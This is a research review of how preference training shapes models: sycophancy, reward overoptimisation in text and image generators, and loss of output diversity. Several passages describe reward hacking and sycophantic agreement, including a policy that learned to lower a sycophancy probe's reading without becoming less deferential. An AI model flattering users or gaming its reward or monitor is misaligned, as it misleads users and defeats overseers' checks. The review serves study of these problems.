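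These results are evidence against the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in such models. They are compatible with the covariance result, which only concerns the change from a given starting point. A model that already sides with the user 92% of the time has little room to do so more often. Yang and colleagues cannot rule out that the answers used for fine-tuning came from models that had become sycophantic through their own preference training. Questions about opinions and personal advice often have no correct answer, so two of the three tests measure something broader than endorsing a false belief.

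*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a very different result for OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and then stayed stable. Much of the DPO data was not rated by humans. A GPT model labelled some pairs, and others simply treated one model's output as preferred to another's. Training on only this second kind of pair made the model more sycophantic than training on the full dataset did. The more sycophantic the model behind the preferred outputs was, relative to the one behind the rejected outputs, the more sycophantic the trained model became, so preference training can pass on a bias that no person expressed.

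Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers conflates how far a user's claim moves a model with how firmly the model already held its answer. Post-training changes that initial firmness much more. How the user objects also matters. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models rarely give up a correct answer when the user merely challenges it, and that this behaviour appears after post-training. In SycEval, by contrast, the objections escalate to include justifications and citations, and the pretrained models gave way in 59% to 78% of cases.

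Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward. They searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead a language model judge to reward agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the value than when they suppressed it. Randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without any training.

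### The agreement penalty

If the reward favours agreement with false claims, developers can subtract a fixed amount from the score of each answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps optimisation from raising agreement above its starting rate:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), with λ = β · ln(M₁/M₀).

The penalty applies only to prompts with a false claim, and λ is zero when the formula gives a negative value. In the worked example, λ is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities of different agreeing answers or of different corrections.

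The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove existing sycophancy. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one value for all prompts. This holds the average rate steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They have not trained a model with the correction, so its effect on helpfulness and other qualities is unknown.

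In the closest experiment, which is older, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations) to detect sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. Best-of-N sampling with the ordinary reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion as N rose to 32, but the penalty reduced this dependence. The test covered praise for poems rather than false claims, and the language model was never trained against the probe, so it could not have learned to evade it.

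In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford student report, Carneiro added a penalty based on a probe to the reward during reinforcement learning. The probe's reading fell more than one standard deviation below the original model's, but a language model judging the answers found no significant change in deference. The policy had learned to lower the probe's reading without becoming less deferential. The effects were small and came from one model and one task, and Carneiro does not claim that such penalties generally fail.

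A reliable detector would have to recognise indirect agreement, such as a reply that never calls the claim true but presents only the evidence for it. It would also have to identify which claims are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. But a system that could reliably identify false claims could be used to reward accuracy directly.

Even a good detector of one bias may also respond to other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which a detector trained to recognise the exploitation of length also recognised sycophancy, and vice versa, because the two look nearly identical in a reward model's internal activations. A penalty based on such a detector could wrongly penalise long answers that correct the user.

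## When the reward rises and quality falls

Training can also lead a model to produce outputs its raters never favoured. In *overoptimisation*, also called reward hacking, the reward model's score rises while human-judged quality falls. Unlike in amplification, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and raters would reject the resulting outputs if they saw them.

### A test with fresh raters

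A developer can test whether the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model or biases in the raters' preferences by showing outputs to new raters who did not label the training data. For each prompt, these raters compare an output from early in training with a later one that the reward model scores higher, without knowing which is which. If they also prefer the later outputs, training has given people what they choose, which may be a real improvement or an amplified bias. If they prefer the earlier outputs, the policy has overoptimised. The new raters must follow the same instructions as the original raters, because if they were told to put accuracy first, for example, they might object to a bias of the original raters rather than to an error of the reward model.

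Suppose a model explains how to descale a kettle in 150 words early in training, but later takes 450 words for the same steps, adding a restated question, two warnings and a summary. If new raters choose the longer answer, the model has amplified their preference for length. If they choose the shorter one, the reward model favours length more than the raters do. In a similar test of reward models by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly shared the models' preference for lists but not for jargon.

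Rising saturation can start as amplification and become overoptimisation as training goes on. Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred images made at high guidance, which tend to have stronger colours, so new raters might well like a somewhat more colourful beach scene. They would probably reject one with orange skin and a neon sea.

The test can only find faults that raters notice. If an answer contains an error that no rater spots, it passes.

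### Text: a large reward model in place of people

Running this test at many points in many training runs would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them. Because the gold model can score any answer without new human labels, they could track both the gold score and the smaller model's score throughout.

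This design separates overoptimisation from amplification. The gold model was trained on human labels, so it may well reflect the raters' preference for length or agreement. If it does, a policy that amplifies that preference loses nothing on the gold score. The gold score falls only when the small reward model's scoring diverges from the gold model's. For the same reason, the experiment cannot detect faults that the gold model fails to penalise, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

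In every setting, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves then follow

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (This b has nothing to do with β, the weight of the KL penalty.) With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

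For the same gain, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than the other method did. The same KL divergence therefore does not mean the same optimisation pressure in both. Plotting the gold score against the small model's score, instead of against KL divergence, made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

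Gao and colleagues link the two constants, a and b, to different kinds of error. Suppose the small model's score is true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better. This kind of error affects a. It makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but more optimisation still brings some improvement. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from, and b mostly captures this effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

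Larger reward models delayed the decline. With reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted reward models of every size, while *b* shrank as the models grew. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

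The effect of data now has a clearer formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for an idealised model that the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most σ√(2 log m). Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), letting the policy move further brings no real gain and risks overoptimisation.

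To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. A curve based on log M did almost as well (99.0%), so the exact shape is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

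The pattern also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted stored answers rather than training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work. The evidence from text models is therefore strong on how one reward model's errors affect agreement with another, but much weaker on when people would start to object to the answers.

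### Training without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two variants: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 replaced human judges in comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

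As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a weak KL constraint, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest model hardly overoptimised when trained with IPO. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so longer summaries alone cannot explain it.

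Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference pairs leaving much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model. One rater prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equal. The policy can therefore minimise the loss by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 0.5% and the unseen answer 99%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so probability can easily shift to unseen ones. In a toy model, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

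### Images: vivid colours, bare scenes and distorted objects

Image generators overoptimise in ways that depend on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, on several rewards for about 3,000 steps each. One was the Human Preference Score (HPS). Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third, ORM, came from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

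Training on HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and striking colours, but they became over-saturated and unrealistic. HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose, while measures of how well the images matched the prompt fell. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of this run because the metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards. Training on the detector or on ORM instead produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, and scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality dropped.

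With every reward, the pictures still had distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers could detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had marked as free of artifacts (visible distortions) and one with artifacts. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, with ties counting as half. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model trained to score images, and ArtifactReward is the team's own detector.

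| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

HPS did no better than chance, and the aesthetic score did worse. Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs identical scores, so training on them provides little signal for removing distortions. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four.

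These results show that the scorers fail to penalise distortions, but not that optimisation causes the distortions. ArtifactReward scores did not improve during training under any of the existing rewards, which could mean that the generator kept its old flaws or that it learned new ones. The over-saturation under HPS is a clearer case of overoptimisation, because it grew with training and the reward favoured it.

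Even there, some quality scores rose. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, HPS training raised the score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.278 to 0.359. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 0.469 to 0.451, improving aesthetics but reducing realism and consistency. The smaller model may have had more to gain before the reward's errors outweighed its benefits. Because GPT-4o gave the ratings, neither result shows which images new human raters would choose.

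Newer scorers can also give flawed images high scores. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt describes only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score.

People may spot flaws in images more readily than in long texts. A viewer sees most of a picture at once, so an extra arm or a neon sky stands out. Reading a long answer takes more work, and a false claim in a fluent paragraph looks true until somebody looks it up. This is an inference, as none of these studies compared how often people catch flaws in the two media. There are exceptions, since padding is obvious in a text and few viewers would count the windows in a picture of a building. If the inference is right, a quick look by a few people is a better safeguard for an image generator than for a chatbot.

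### How well the remedies work

A KL penalty is the standard defence, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably change the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only stopped the policy from moving as far, much like ending training early. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

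Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Flow-GRPO* that a KL penalty clearly helped in image generation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which automatically checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the penalty. DeQA, an automatic quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because it preserved quality at the same high reward, though it required longer training.

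The two findings may differ because the rewards cover different things. Gao and colleagues' reward models are meant to predict overall quality. GenEval ignores lighting, sharpness and style, so these can deteriorate without lowering the reward, and only the KL penalty discourages this. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a predictor of human preference, image quality held up without the penalty, though the pictures became less varied. However, the metrics used to judge quality overlap with PickScore and could share its errors. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking in a newer generator trained on several rewards at once. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

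Early stopping works only if developers can tell when quality has peaked, and they can't tell from the reward because it keeps rising. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither the training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs tracked the win rate within a given model size. Developers therefore need fresh human ratings during training, or a judge they trust more than the reward model. A single stopping point would also probably be too late for some prompts and too early for others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that the range of rewards an image generator can reach varies considerably from prompt to prompt.

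Developers can also combine several reward models into an ensemble. For text, these are usually similar models trained separately, and the policy is trained on their average or lowest score. An output that exploits one model's error is less likely to get a high score from all of them, unless they share the error. The title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

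For images, developers more often combine rewards that measure different things. Optimising one can lower the others. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP's score for the match between image and prompt, that score rose by 7.3% after 400 steps, while scores from two predictors of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the object detector made training more stable but did not remove the saturated colours and distorted objects. They call this a partial remedy, though the improvement on WISE was considerable. The larger Janus-Pro scored 0.516 there with both rewards, compared with 0.451 with HPS alone and 0.469 with the detector alone.

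Ba and colleagues set a separate target for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores that the generator's own images have reached, rather than simply adding the rewards up. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of collapse, removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. The method won nearly 80% of comparisons in human evaluations, which is better evidence than another automatic score would be. However, it combines several changes, so the win rate doesn't show how much each one contributed. Only 17.1% of the method's images improved on all four rewards.

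Collecting fresh comparisons, as in the between-rounds loop, addresses the cause most directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit with their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and refit the reward model before each one, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they did not test it experimentally. It also predicts no improvement in the part of the shortfall that comes from random error. Without fresh comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent played endless volleys, but that result does not show how often developers need to collect them.

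A detector for a known flaw can help when the other rewards all miss that flaw. ArtifactReward is the probability that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains artifacts. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to search automatically for the wording of the question that best separated clean images from flawed ones, without retraining the model. If those images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy is too optimistic.

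Adding ArtifactReward raised the WISE score in all ten comparisons, across five reward settings and two model sizes. The largest change was in realism, which rose from 0.475 to 0.661 in the larger model trained with HPS. Aesthetic scores often fell, as expected if the colours became less exaggerated. But the detector is a learned model that gets one pair in five wrong. A generator trained against it for long enough could learn to produce the distortions it misses, much as Carneiro's language model learned to evade a sycophancy probe.

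## Why outputs become less varied

A reward model scores one output at a time, so it doesn't penalize a policy for producing similar outputs. If ten people ask for a portrait of a sailor and all receive nearly the same face in the same golden light, each picture can still earn a high score. New raters who compare single pictures would miss the problem too. Researchers call a severe loss of variety *mode collapse*, where a mode is a kind of output that a model produces especially often.

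### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of variety. *Per-input diversity* is how much a model's outputs differ when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. A model with little of it, asked five times for a joke about coffee, tells the same joke each time. *Cross-input diversity* is how much the outputs differ when the model answers many different prompts once each. A model with little of it may begin a joke, a wedding toast and a bedtime story in the same way.

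Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. They measured per-input diversity by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the results, and cross-input diversity by taking one output per prompt and scoring the 500 together.

Researchers commonly use three scores to measure how varied text outputs are. A lexical score counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. A semantic score uses a network to turn each output into a vector, then subtracts the average cosine similarity between pairs from one. A logical score uses a classifier to check whether sentences from different outputs contradict or imply one another, and rises with the number of contradictions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) added the Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different outputs, from 1 for sixteen identical answers to 16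 for sixteen unrelated ones.

Lexical and semantic diversity scores can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by the base version of Olmo 3 with stories by its final reasoning version. The final version's wording was more varied (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories were more alike in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for image generators with 800 prompts for each of four aspects: faces, artistic style, layout, and photographic tone. The prompts request specific attributes, such as a named style, so the benchmark mainly measures variety across prompts, and a generator that scores badly has also failed to follow instructions.

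### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some narrowing does no harm. A model might solve a school mathematics problem in 9 of 16 attempts and give a different wrong answer in each of the other seven. Training that makes all 16 attempts correct removes unwanted variety.

Stories are different, because many answers can be equally good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a story about a bear, and three outputs all began with an old bear ambling through a forest. A differently worded request produced a story about a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle, so the model could write a story that the ordinary prompt had not produced.

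Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured semantic diversity among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct outputs. The share was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Even on that last set, a comparison of program structure suggested that correct solutions had become more alike.

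Less variety also makes it less useful to ask a model the same question several times. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points, but the reasoning version's by only 0.4. The smaller gain matters little here, because the reasoning version is right 93% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because the models had converged on the misconception.

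For creative writing, the number of effectively different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after training. A language model judge rated the trained models' stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Training therefore helps someone who wants one story, but may not help a teacher who needs 30 different ones.

### How a small lead becomes a single style

Suppose that people like photographic and painterly portraits equally, and that the reference model produces each half the time. If people make 400 comparisons between the two styles, there is about a one-in-three chance that one style will win at least 52.5% of them. The Bradley–Terry model converts a 52.5% win rate into a reward gap of 0.1, and the reweighting formula then multiplies the odds of the leading style by exp(0.1/β).

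| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of the leading style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99% |

If the two scores were exactly equal, the styles would stay at 50% each for any β. Reweighting therefore changes the proportions only when the scores differ, but the difference need not reflect anything people care about.

The KL penalty can allow a large loss of variety for a small gain in reward. If a policy stops producing 90% of the reference model's answers and keeps the rest in their original proportions, its KL divergence from the reference model is log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.12. Dropping those answers therefore improves the training objective if the remaining ones average over 0.12 more reward than the full set.

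Averaging different tastes creates such gaps. In the earlier example of 100 raters, short replies scored 0.32 higher than detailed ones. At β = 0.1, a model that initially gave both kinds equally often would give short replies 96% of the time, and the 40 raters who wanted detail would rarely get it. There is little direct evidence for this cause. The semantic diversity of answers from Olmo 3's reasoning version fell by 78% on PRISM's prompts, many of which concern contested values. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning on answers from only two teacher models, a cause unrelated to disagreement among raters. They also point out that diversity scores cannot show which viewpoints have disappeared.

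Zhang and colleagues propose a cause that would operate even if all raters agreed and the reward model predicted them perfectly. *Typicality bias* is a tendency to prefer familiar text, which psychologists have linked to the ease of processing it. The team models the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The log-probability under the base model measures how typical the text is. With this reward, the ideal policy becomes

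π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and α is 0.5. At β = 0.5, γ is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. At β = 0.1, γ is 6 and the first joke's share rises to 98%. In both cases, the first joke gains share only because the base model already told it most often.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models. Raters found the more probable answers more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

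This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence about why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so raters may prefer the more probable one because it is better written. The estimates also do not predict how far a policy will narrow, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

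### Text: which training stage narrows the outputs

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF with PPO, using models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The models summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions, and GPT-4 judged the results. The team also tested the models on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, especially when the new inputs differed more from the training data. But it substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt and, on some measures, made answers to different prompts more alike. Best-of-16 was used to check whether the reward model or the policy training caused such differences.

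That study used the fine-tuned model as its baseline, so it could not show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues measured this in three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think version learned to reason from two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from a broader range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

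| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO considerably reduced the variety of the Instruct version's outputs but had less effect on Think, which had little variety left to lose. The fine-tuning data for Instruct restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost, so broader sources helped, though both versions ended with about the same variety. Many of the DPO pairs did not come from human raters, so these figures are better evidence about the training method than about human taste.

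Other models lose variety at different stages. When Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems, its semantic diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, roughly halving at each stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the target distribution on some datasets. Supervised fine-tuning clearly accounts for much of the narrowing in some models, but the evidence doesn't support naming either it or preference training as the general cause.

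Researchers can sometimes trace a repeated pattern to particular data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who linked one open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Outputs can vary very little even when a model is asked to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where all options should be equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap between the options' raw scores (logits) exceeded 14, giving odds of more than a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature to 2, which flattens the probabilities, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

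Different models also make some of the same choices. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most of the tested models preferred option C whatever it contained, and they tended to choose "Maybe" over "Yes" and "No". They differed on other tasks, with Gemini 3.1 favouring regular patterns and Claude 4.6 slightly irregular ones. Models also have their own habits in fiction. For example, Gemma often names its characters Elara. These comparisons don't isolate human feedback as the cause, since the models may also share training data.

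### Images: one look for many requests

Chen and colleagues call it *preference mode collapse* when an image generator converges on a narrow, high-scoring style during reinforcement learning. They trained FLUX.1 Dev, an open image generator, on version 2.1 of the Human Preference Score (HPS) with four methods, including their own, D²-Align. The table shows the reward and the DivGenBench variety scores. Higher variety scores mean more variety for every aspect except faces, where lower scores do.

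| Training | HPS | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods with the highest reward lost variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO's coverage of the requested styles fell by three-quarters. In Chen and colleagues' examples, both methods produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people, and used their usual lighting even when prompts asked for dark or black-and-white pictures.

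The style that takes over depends on the reward. Training on HPS tends to produce smooth, glossy pictures with the saturated colours described earlier. When Hong and colleagues trained on an object detector, they got simple, object-centred scenes that were also less diverse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, links the recognisable "Midjourney look" to preference learning. The experiments with FLUX make this link plausible but cannot confirm it for commercial generators, whose developers rarely publish their training data and rewards.

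A uniform look is most damaging when the user has asked for something plain or deliberately unattractive. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks for minimalism but the picture is oily and over-rendered. A person gave it a low score, while the scorer, HPS, gave it a high one. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture lowered its HPS score, bringing it closer to human judgement. The minimalist example shows that HPS can give a high score to a picture in the wrong style, but not that it marks down pictures in the right one. Testing that would require many pairs of images for the same prompt, one plain as requested and the other polished but wrong. Chen and colleagues give no error rate for such pairs.

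### Recovering variety and what it costs

Users can recover some variety by changing the prompt. In verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. They tested it mainly on models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Average semantic diversity rose from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes.

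Much of the gain came from simply asking for a list. Requesting five jokes without probabilities already reached 58.8%, and human ratings of variety followed the same pattern, at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but asking larger models to reason first improved both quality and variety.

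In Tülu 3 after DPO, verbalized sampling raised the diversity of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level. Many of the alternatives had therefore survived training. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that changing how a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, because turning off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore variety. However, they did not test asking for a list of responses, as verbalized sampling does. The two results are compatible, since a model can retain alternatives that it seldom produces in response to an ordinary request.

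Changing the training can help those users too. One proposal reverses the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. The penalty is then infinite if the policy stops producing even one of those outputs, whereas the standard penalty for dropping nine-tenths of them is only 2.3β. Other proposals add a constraint that keeps the policy's probabilities spread out, or use variety as a criterion when choosing preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues list these methods but do not test them.

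Skipping supervised fine-tuning and DPO preserved variety in RL-Zero, but its versions solved only 50–61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Its stories were no better than the base model's.

D²-Align corrects the reward instead. Chen and colleagues first freeze the generator and learn a shift in the prompt's numerical encoding that raises the scores of existing images. They then train the generator on scores calculated with this shift, which is meant to correct for the scorer's general bias towards certain looks. The generator's outputs were more varied than before training on all four measures, but HPS rose by only 0.033, compared with 0.057 for Flow-GRPO. The smaller HPS gain may not matter to people, since two other preference predictors, ImageReward and PickScore, rated D²-Align above the alternatives trained on HPS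 alone, and it had the highest win rate in the team's user study. However, Chen and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

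## Whether feedback makes models use the image

A vision-language model can give a correct answer without using the picture. If a user asks what colour a fire engine is, "red" will usually be right. An answer is *grounded* if it depends on what the image shows, so a model that would say "red" whatever the picture showed gives an ungrounded answer, even if the fire engine is red. A grounded answer can also be wrong, as when a model misreads a blurred 8 on a number plate as a 3. That answer still depends on the image, because a different plate would have led to a different answer.

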